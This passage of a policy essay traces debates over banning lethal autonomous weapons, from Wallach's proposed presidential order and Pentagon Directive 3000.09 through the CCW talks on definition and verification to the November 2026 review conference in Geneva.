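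Wallach could reply that a declaration only recognises existing law, but that was contested too. Anderson and Waxman pointed out that the law prohibits weapons that cannot be aimed at a specific target and weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. A machine that chooses its own target need not be either kind of weapon. Even people who shared Wallach's aim doubted his legal claim. In the *Principle of Humanity* essay on ICRAC's website, Gubrud argued that human control had to be declared as a new principle because the threat was new. O'Connell, a specialist in international law, found some support for the rule in existing law in *Banning Autonomous Killing*, but only by "inference and analogy". She therefore proposed a treaty that would say much the same as Wallach's order, and thought that negotiating one could help to create a customary rule even if the talks failed.

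The strong form could also have embarrassed the government issuing it. O'Connell's list of existing weapons includes the US Navy's CAPTOR, a mine that can fire a torpedo at a submarine by itself. If the law already forbade machines to initiate attacks on people, the Navy would have had to explain why this did not apply to attacks on submarine crews.

A later president could revoke the order. The strong form would be somewhat more durable, since the new administration would have to explain why attacks that the United States had called illegal were now legal, perhaps to allies who had adopted the same position. But governments sometimes change their legal views, and neither form would bind Russia or China.

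The order avoids the problem of verification because it would bind the United States whatever other countries did. This makes it quick to adopt, but it also gives American commanders a reason to resist, since they would give up an option without knowing whether their rivals had done the same. Wallach did not expect the order to be enough by itself, and in the January article he left room for a new treaty to codify the prohibition.

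### The Pentagon chooses review

On 19 November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a treaty banning the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. Its initial evaluation was that such weapons appeared unable to comply with key principles of humanitarian law. *Main Themes in Chapters 12 and 13*, Howard's 2021 lecture slides on a later book by Wallach, reduces the report's core argument to a syllogism: morality requires emotion, computers cannot feel emotion, so nobody should allow computers to make ethical decisions. Arkin would reject the first premise, at least for soldiers, since he counted a robot's lack of fear and anger as an advantage. Wallach described his own principle as less than the absolute ban that Human Rights Watch wanted.

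The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", followed within days. It is dated 21 November, and *The Need for New Law to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, gives the same date. Yale Scientific gives 19 November, while Altmann and colleagues put the release three days after the report and Wallach puts it four days after.

The directive set rules for review instead of the prohibition Wallach had asked for. Weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not specify what level is appropriate. It exempts semi-autonomous weapons from special review, and also supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases and vehicles with people in them against sudden attacks, as long as these supervised weapons do not select humans as targets.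 Most other autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before development and again before deployment, though the deputy secretary of defence can waive this review in cases of urgent military need.

Under these rules, the Pentagon could field a sentry gun without any special review if the gun waits for a guard's approval before firing. The directive doesn't forbid a gun that fires after ten seconds or one that fires with nobody watching, but the Pentagon would need the senior officials' approval for either, because both select human targets. The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023, keeping the standard of appropriate human judgment and the senior reviews, and adding a working group to advise the reviewers.

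Some readers nevertheless took the directive for a ban. *US killer robot policy* (2013) objected that people had mistaken it for a promise that a human would always decide, or even for a ten-year moratorium. According to The Fiscal Times, military leaders were still saying in 2016 that it forbade automated decisions to kill.

Wallach saw the directive as an attempt to calm the public and head off outside regulation. He noted its eight references to minimising failures that could lead to unintended engagements or loss of control. His main objection was that careful American testing would not make anyone else careful, and might encourage an arms race. He thought the Pentagon should have declared a five-year moratorium on deployment, which would have given it time to consult allies and shown defence companies that they had no ready buyer. But he admitted that nobody expected autonomous weapons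 capable of precision targeting within five years, and that a pause was unlikely to reassure other countries.

Anderson and Waxman defended the general approach of the directive. They expected a ban treaty to attract states that had no plans to build the weapons and to have little effect on those that did. They also feared that a ban on development would prevent people from finding out whether autonomous weapons could spare civilians. They argued that the United States should instead review each weapon as it developed, publish the principles it applied, and work out common standards with its allies. In their view, early systems could follow rules much simpler than the full law of war, such as never firing when a person is within a set distance of the target. They cited the Pentagon lawyers who had rejected blinding lasers in the 1990s as evidence that internal review can stop a weapon.

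This plan has more in common with Wallach's than the dispute over *mala in se* suggests. Both start with American policy, rely on allies to follow and aim to shape expectations before the technology is settled. Both would also struggle to restrain states that do not follow. Anderson and Waxman expected someone, perhaps in China or Russia, to sell a robot that shoots at whoever is firing a weapon, without regard for nearby civilians. Their proposal depends on outsiders trusting reviews whose results the Pentagon would mostly keep secret, whereas a presidential prohibition would at least have given critics a clear promise to hold the government to.

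### From the campaign to the open letter

The president did not issue the order. Yale Scientific reported in 2014 that the proposal was still circulating and had the support of several former generals, but Wallach called it "small potatoes" compared with the international campaign. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, coordinated by Human Rights Watch, had launched at the British Parliament on 23 April 2013 and grew to 48 organisations in 23 countries.

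In May Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, presented a report to the Human Rights Council. He doubted that robots could comply with the law and argued that they "should not have the power of life and death over human beings", in the words of a summary reproduced in Lawfare's *Autonomous Weapons Systems*. He asked every state to suspend the testing, production, transfer, deployment and use of lethal autonomous robots until governments had agreed on an international framework, and proposed a panel of experts to help develop one. Like Wallach's order, these national moratoria could begin without a treaty. They did not depend on American leadership, but they also did not rest on a claim that existing law already settled the matter.

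Anderson and Waxman replied in the same Lawfare article that a moratorium would raise the same problems of definition as a ban and would be just as unlikely to attract the states that had invested the most in the technology.

The states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects, first discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva in May 2014 and met again in April 2015. More than eighty sent representatives to the first meeting, according to Crootof. Both meetings were informal discussions among experts, with no mandate to negotiate a treaty. The phrase "lethal autonomous weapons systems", coined by the chair of the 2014 meeting, caused confusion. The chair assured Gubrud that "lethal" was not meant to exclude robots with Tasers or weapons that attack only vehicles and buildings. Wallach had avoided the ambiguity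 about Tasers by including nonlethal force in the January wording of his order.

On 28 July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with large-scale risks from technology, released an open letter at an artificial intelligence conference in Buenos Aires. More than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed it, according to Sauer's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* (2016). They warned of an arms race in military AI and called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control".

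The researchers were asking for the kind of international ban that Wallach and Allen had thought would be hard to write. Their example of what they meant was small armed quadcopters that search for and kill people who meet set criteria. They excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones for which humans make all the targeting decisions. These examples settle some cases, but Howard asks how anyone would distinguish offensive autonomous weapons from defensive ones, and "meaningful human control" does not settle the case of the guard who says "Go". Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable* predicted that the campaign would succeed but still asked, "What exactly are we banning, and when?"

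The letter contained no plan for verification. Its signatories feared that autonomous weapons would become cheap and common because, unlike nuclear weapons, they need no rare materials. This was a reason to act before an arms race began, but it also makes a ban harder to enforce. The signatories pointed to earlier treaties on chemical weapons, but inspectors cannot detect a weapon's autonomy by taking a sample, as they can with nerve gas.

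## How the paper's claims have fared, from 2015 to November 2026

In April 2016 Wallach testified at the third informal CCW meeting in Geneva, which 94 states attended. He developed the argument a year later in *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. He now described himself as a long-time supporter of a ban, but he still thought it fitted poorly, if at all, into traditional arms control, largely because of the problems of definition and verification that he and Allen had raised in 2013.

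### Defining autonomy

In the 2017 article, Wallach argues that lethal autonomy is "a feature set" that engineers can add to many weapons, perhaps all, rather than a weapon itself. Traditional limits on range, payload or location do not work for a feature that a tank, a submarine or a sentry gun could have.

In his example, soldiers load explosives onto Big Dog, a walking robot made by Boston Dynamics, give it the coordinates of an enemy outpost and program it to explode on arrival. While the robot is walking, the outpost becomes a makeshift hospital for injured civilians. The robot explodes there as instructed, without any malfunction, and the order may have been lawful when the soldiers gave it. To prevent the deaths, a treaty would have to require someone to inspect the site just before the explosion. Wallach called such a machine a "dumb" autonomous weapon, and suggested that people should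 perhaps fear it as much as an intelligent one.

But a cruise missile could also hit the hospital, since commanders can do little or nothing to redirect it after launch. Big Dog is slower, which leaves more time for the site to change, but the problem is the same. A rule strict enough to stop the robot would therefore restrict missiles that many states already own. Wallach expected states to insist on a definition that excluded those missiles.

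Some delegations also chose definitions that suited their aims. By Wallach's account, Britain used "autonomy" only for machines with nearly human capabilities, which excluded anything engineers could build soon. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots preferred a definition that covered any task performed without immediate human intervention.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who addressed the 2015 meeting in Geneva, thought the matter was simpler. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology), he writes that there is "no mystery" in the UN definition, which is essentially the usual one. He compares an autonomous weapon to a chess program. People write the program and press "start", but they do not choose its moves, and it soon reaches positions nobody has seen before. An autonomous weapon likewise chooses its targets from camera images taken after launch, which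 its operator could not have known in advance.

Big Dog is not autonomous by Russell's test, because the soldiers chose the target. The test therefore excludes Wallach's example, which is reasonable if the aim is to regulate machines that choose whom to attack. It does not settle the case of the guard who says "Go" to the sentry gun.

Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, considered the attempt to define a class of weapons a mistake from the start. He would instead divide an attack into functions, such as finding, tracking, selecting and engaging a target, and regulate which of them a machine may perform, especially the last two. States would be obliged to keep human control over the use of force, and the control required would depend on the target and the surroundings. A frigate's defences could briefly fire on their own at incoming missiles on the open sea and still be under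 human control, but a person who understands the situation would have to trigger every shell fired from a tank in a city.

Sauer accepts Wallach's point about features and bases his approach to regulation on it. This approach also avoids the argument about whether missile defences are "automatic" or "autonomous". But a standard that changes with the circumstances gives each government more room to claim that its weapons meet it.

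Negotiators in Geneva kept looking for a definition. In 2023 the CCW states instructed an expert group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group's Dutch chair developed these elements in a "rolling text", a draft revised between sessions. In October 2025, Liu's *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* still listed the definition and human control as key disagreements.

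The December 2025 draft, CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by ..." in those tasks. A weapon still qualifies if an operator set the parameters of its targets, or if it can be used merely to injure people or damage objects. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* explains that the chair added the provision on parameters out of concern that the word "identify" would narrow the scope. Without it, a state might have argued that its operators had already identified the targets by describing them in advance. The chair also removed a passage defining "lethal", a word that had caused confusion since 2014.

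Under this wording, the sentry gun that fires after ten seconds would still count as autonomous, but Big Dog probably would not, because it does not identify or select anything.

The chair issued further drafts in 2026, and delegations asked what a later version meant by a "specific group of targets". According to an unofficial United Nations transcript, the chair answered that the people planning or carrying out the attack must have determined the group themselves, for example by picking out a particular formation. A system is still covered if they specify only a class of targets and the system determines which objects to attack. The Harpy would therefore be covered because it searches for radars in general, while a weapon sent against a particular column of tanks might not be.

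On 5 September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining autonomous weapons, according to an AFP report in Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) criticized the expert group's final report for omitting some of the progress made, but called the text a sufficient basis for negotiations. Wallach and Allen had said that defining these weapons would be difficult, and states needed twelve years of talks to agree on a definition. The agreement nevertheless supports Gubrud's reply that negotiators can stipulate a boundary when they want one.

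Defining autonomous weapons does not settle which of them states should forbid. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the law of war, wants to treat them differently according to their risks. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025) calls for an international instrument that prohibits unacceptable systems and restricts the others. In a March 2026 paper, the ICRC explained that attacks on people are especially difficult to conduct lawfully because a person's status and protection can change rapidly just before a strike. For example, a soldier may drop a rifle and surrender.

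The ICRC notes that militaries already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships in places without civilians, often under human supervision, though it also sees a trend towards looser limits on targets and locations. A ban on using them to attack people would therefore leave much of the existing practice unaffected, but it would apply to the sentry gun, however well the gun performed.

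### Verification

Wallach describes the verification problem more concretely in his 2017 article, where he writes that the difference between a lethal and a non-lethal robot may be little more than "a few lines of code or a switch". A state could remove the code before an inspection and restore it afterwards. He thought that schemes such as Gubrud and Altmann's would be extremely difficult and costly to enforce. The objection about cost is fair, but their main proposal was to check records of human commands, which did not depend on finding the code.

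Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons often point out that states have banned blinding lasers and anti-personnel landmines without requiring inspections. Instead, humanitarian organisations watch for violations and publicly condemn them. The ICRC (2026) cited the laser ban again that August as proof that states can prohibit a weapon before its use becomes widespread. Wallach agreed that a ban on autonomous weapons would have to rely on the same kind of monitoring, but he considered lasers and mines easier to define and their use easier to prove. An autonomous drone may leave the same crater as one flown by a pilot, and its owner has good reason to hide that it was autonomous.

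An incident in Libya shows how hard it can be to tell whether a weapon acted autonomously. Russell, citing a 2021 UN report, says that Kargu drones autonomously hunted retreating fighters there in 2020. But the words he quotes from the report, "hunted down and remotely engaged", do not show whether a person chose the targets. Investigators would probably need the drones' software or their operators' records to find out.

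Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, used the history of arms control to explain why some limits hold. States must want the limit, which depends on how they weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible it seems. The limit must also be feasible, which requires a clear line between what is allowed and what is forbidden, rules that armed forces can follow in war, and a way to see whether others comply. It also helps if only a few states' cooperation is essential.

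The laser ban meets most of these conditions. It covers only lasers intended to blind permanently, so armies may still dazzle an enemy temporarily. Complete bans have also generally lasted better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. States tried to restrict how submarines attacked ships and where aircraft dropped bombs, but both sets of limits collapsed in wartime.

Autonomous weapons compare badly with blinding lasers on nearly every condition. Sauer called the lasers an "exotic niche capability" that states could give up at little perceived cost, whereas autonomy promises large swarms, plus the speed and independence from radio links that Sparrow described. The technology is also widely available, so many states would have to cooperate. Scharre and Lamberth share Wallach's worry about hidden software.

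They suggest several ways around the software problem. Inspectors might monitor software continuously for changes, or engineers might build a restriction into the hardware so that an update could not remove it. Both would need technical advances. States could instead regulate behaviour that others can observe, such as how uncrewed ships act near foreign vessels, or restrict access to specialised computer chips. Their simplest suggestion is to ban all small armed drones, whether a person or software controls them. Cold War treaties likewise banned whole classes of missile because inspectors would have struggled to check which ones carried nuclear warheads. Altmann's proposal to ban all new armed uncrewed vehicles follows the same reasoning.

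Russell describes a narrower compromise that advocates and opponents of autonomous weapons discussed in Boston in 2019. It would require autonomous weapons to exceed a minimum weight and carry a minimum explosive payload, which would rule out swarms of tiny machines that hunt people. The precedent is the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams and has held, at least approximately, since then.

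Weighing drones would be enough to enforce a ban on small autonomous ones only if small remotely piloted drones were banned too. Otherwise, an inspector would still have to find out whether a particular small drone can attack by itself, which depends on hidden software. Banning both kinds would deprive armies of the small piloted drones that many now use. Russell was also concerned that a size limit would in practice mean accepting that larger machines may decide whom to kill.

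Wallach thought a ban was worth having even if nobody could fully enforce it. He expected it to be violated more often than the bans on chemical and biological weapons, but noted that violations in Iraq and Syria had not led other states to adopt those weapons. Scharre and Lamberth put less trust in condemnation. In their view, fear that the enemy will reply in kind is what restrains armies during a war, and Syria's government used gas on people who could not retaliate that way. Both condemnation and retaliation require someone to establish that a violation has occurred, which is much harder for a hidden software function than for nerve gas. The paper's doubts about verification have therefore held up better than its doubts about definition.

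### Wallach's ten-point plan

Wallach's 2017 article sets out a plan whose first point follows the same approach as his presidential order. States would begin with the principle that machines should not make life-and-death decisions and discuss marginal cases later. He accepted that some cases would always be ambiguous.

The plan is stricter about human control than this beginning suggests. Designated personnel would have to authorise each potentially lethal attack in real time. It would not be enough to give an order in advance, or to have a guard supervise a gun that can fire without approval. The presidential order proposed in 2013 remains as the third point, but Wallach now wanted campaigners to petition the leaders of all states for such declarations, with the American order as one example.

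He then recommended starting with the weapons that almost nobody would defend, such as autonomous systems able to launch nuclear warheads. He measured risk as the probability of an event multiplied by its consequences, so a machine gun is much less risky than a nuclear missile that is equally likely to malfunction. Campaigners could use the worst cases to argue for a broad ban with a procedure for adding exceptions. Defences against incoming missiles would be exempt from the start. States might later exempt machines that protect refugees, or weapons that attack only uncrewed submarines. Whoever wanted an exception would have to ensure that the weapon was controllable and that people remained accountable for it.

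Wallach's plan reverses the usual burden of proof. Under the Pentagon's directive, officials decide case by case whether their own weapons are acceptable, whereas Wallach would forbid autonomous attacks unless a state could justify an exception. The plan also has some support in Scharre and Lamberth's history. In the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, the prohibition is simple and the complicated exceptions are in the definitions. But the negotiators of those treaties wrote the exceptions into the text. If Wallach's marginal cases stayed open, states would lack the clear line that Scharre and Lamberth consider essential.

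Wallach later became more pessimistic about whether humans could control autonomous weapons systems (AWS). In *Is Humanity Risking Disaster?* (2023), an essay based on a speech he gave that February at a summit in The Hague, he wrote that "Meaningful human control of AWS appears impossible." Generals at the summit had argued that responsible commanders would provide this control. Wallach asked his readers to imagine a commander who launches an armed drone to save lives, knowing that it has an 87% chance of success but not that it also has a 1% chance of escalating the conflict. If the conflict escalates, the commander will probably escape blame because the decision looked reasonable. Systems that learn make this worse, since new inputs can change their behaviour and they would need almost constant testing.

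The example shows that a commander can be responsible for a launch without controlling its consequences, but not that control is impossible for every autonomous weapon. Sauer's frigate fires briefly at missiles in open water, and its crew can predict fairly well what it will do. Wallach's claim is strongest for learning systems that carry powerful munitions and operate where people live.

He also said he had little confidence that a ban would work, because of the same difficulties with compliance and verification. He still urged governments to agree on standards, and welcomed a political declaration on military AI that the United States had just released. He wrote that the declaration acknowledged problems with autonomy in warfare but made no concrete reference to autonomous weapons. The declaration fell far short of the prohibition he had wanted a president to announce.

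### The review conference of November 2026

Automated Decision Research reported that by September 2026 more than 70 states supported using the expert group's work as a basis for negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting them at the CCW review conference, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report on ABC News.

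The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to a Reuters report in The News International, *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The convention has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any member can block an agreement.

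ThePrint reported in March that Russia and the United States had argued that existing law was sufficient. The strong form of Wallach's presidential order rested on a similar premise, that existing law already covered autonomous weapons. But the two governments concluded that states needed no new rules.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that advocates binding rules, but the main outcome matches the agency reports. The original proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Friday night, its supporters had offered an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to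 both wordings. An hour and a half later, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

The states agreed on 21 November to spend up to two more years developing an instrument, but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called this a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

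Wallach expected states to accept a principle more readily than a definition. In September 2026 they agreed on a definition, but in November they could not agree even to mention prohibitions. This suggests that the dispute over definitions had partly concealed a more basic unwillingness to accept limits. It is not quite a test of his plan, though, because a government might endorse a moral principle while refusing to negotiate a treaty. The successive drafts that Løvold describes also do not mention verification. Distrust of rivals may have made some governments less willing to commit, but the talks ended before states had to decide how to check compliance.

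The loss of the prohibitions may matter more than the uncertainty over whether the new instrument will be legally binding. Scharre and Lamberth found that an agreement's legal status had little or no effect on whether states kept it. States broke binding treaties in both world wars, and have followed some informal agreements for decades. But a successful agreement needs a clear line between what it allows and what it prohibits, and the mandate adopted in Geneva does not require the new instrument to draw one.

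Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be prepared to consider a process outside the convention. The precedent is the Ottawa treaty, which states negotiated separately after the CCW failed to ban anti-personnel mines in the 1990s. By the time of Wallach's 2017 article, 162 countries had committed themselves to it. Wallach thought the CCW's failure on mines gave supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons some leverage, because a second failure could damage the whole convention, but this did not persuade Russia. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons would not need Russian or American consent, but the United States, Russia and China all stayed out of the Ottawa treaty.
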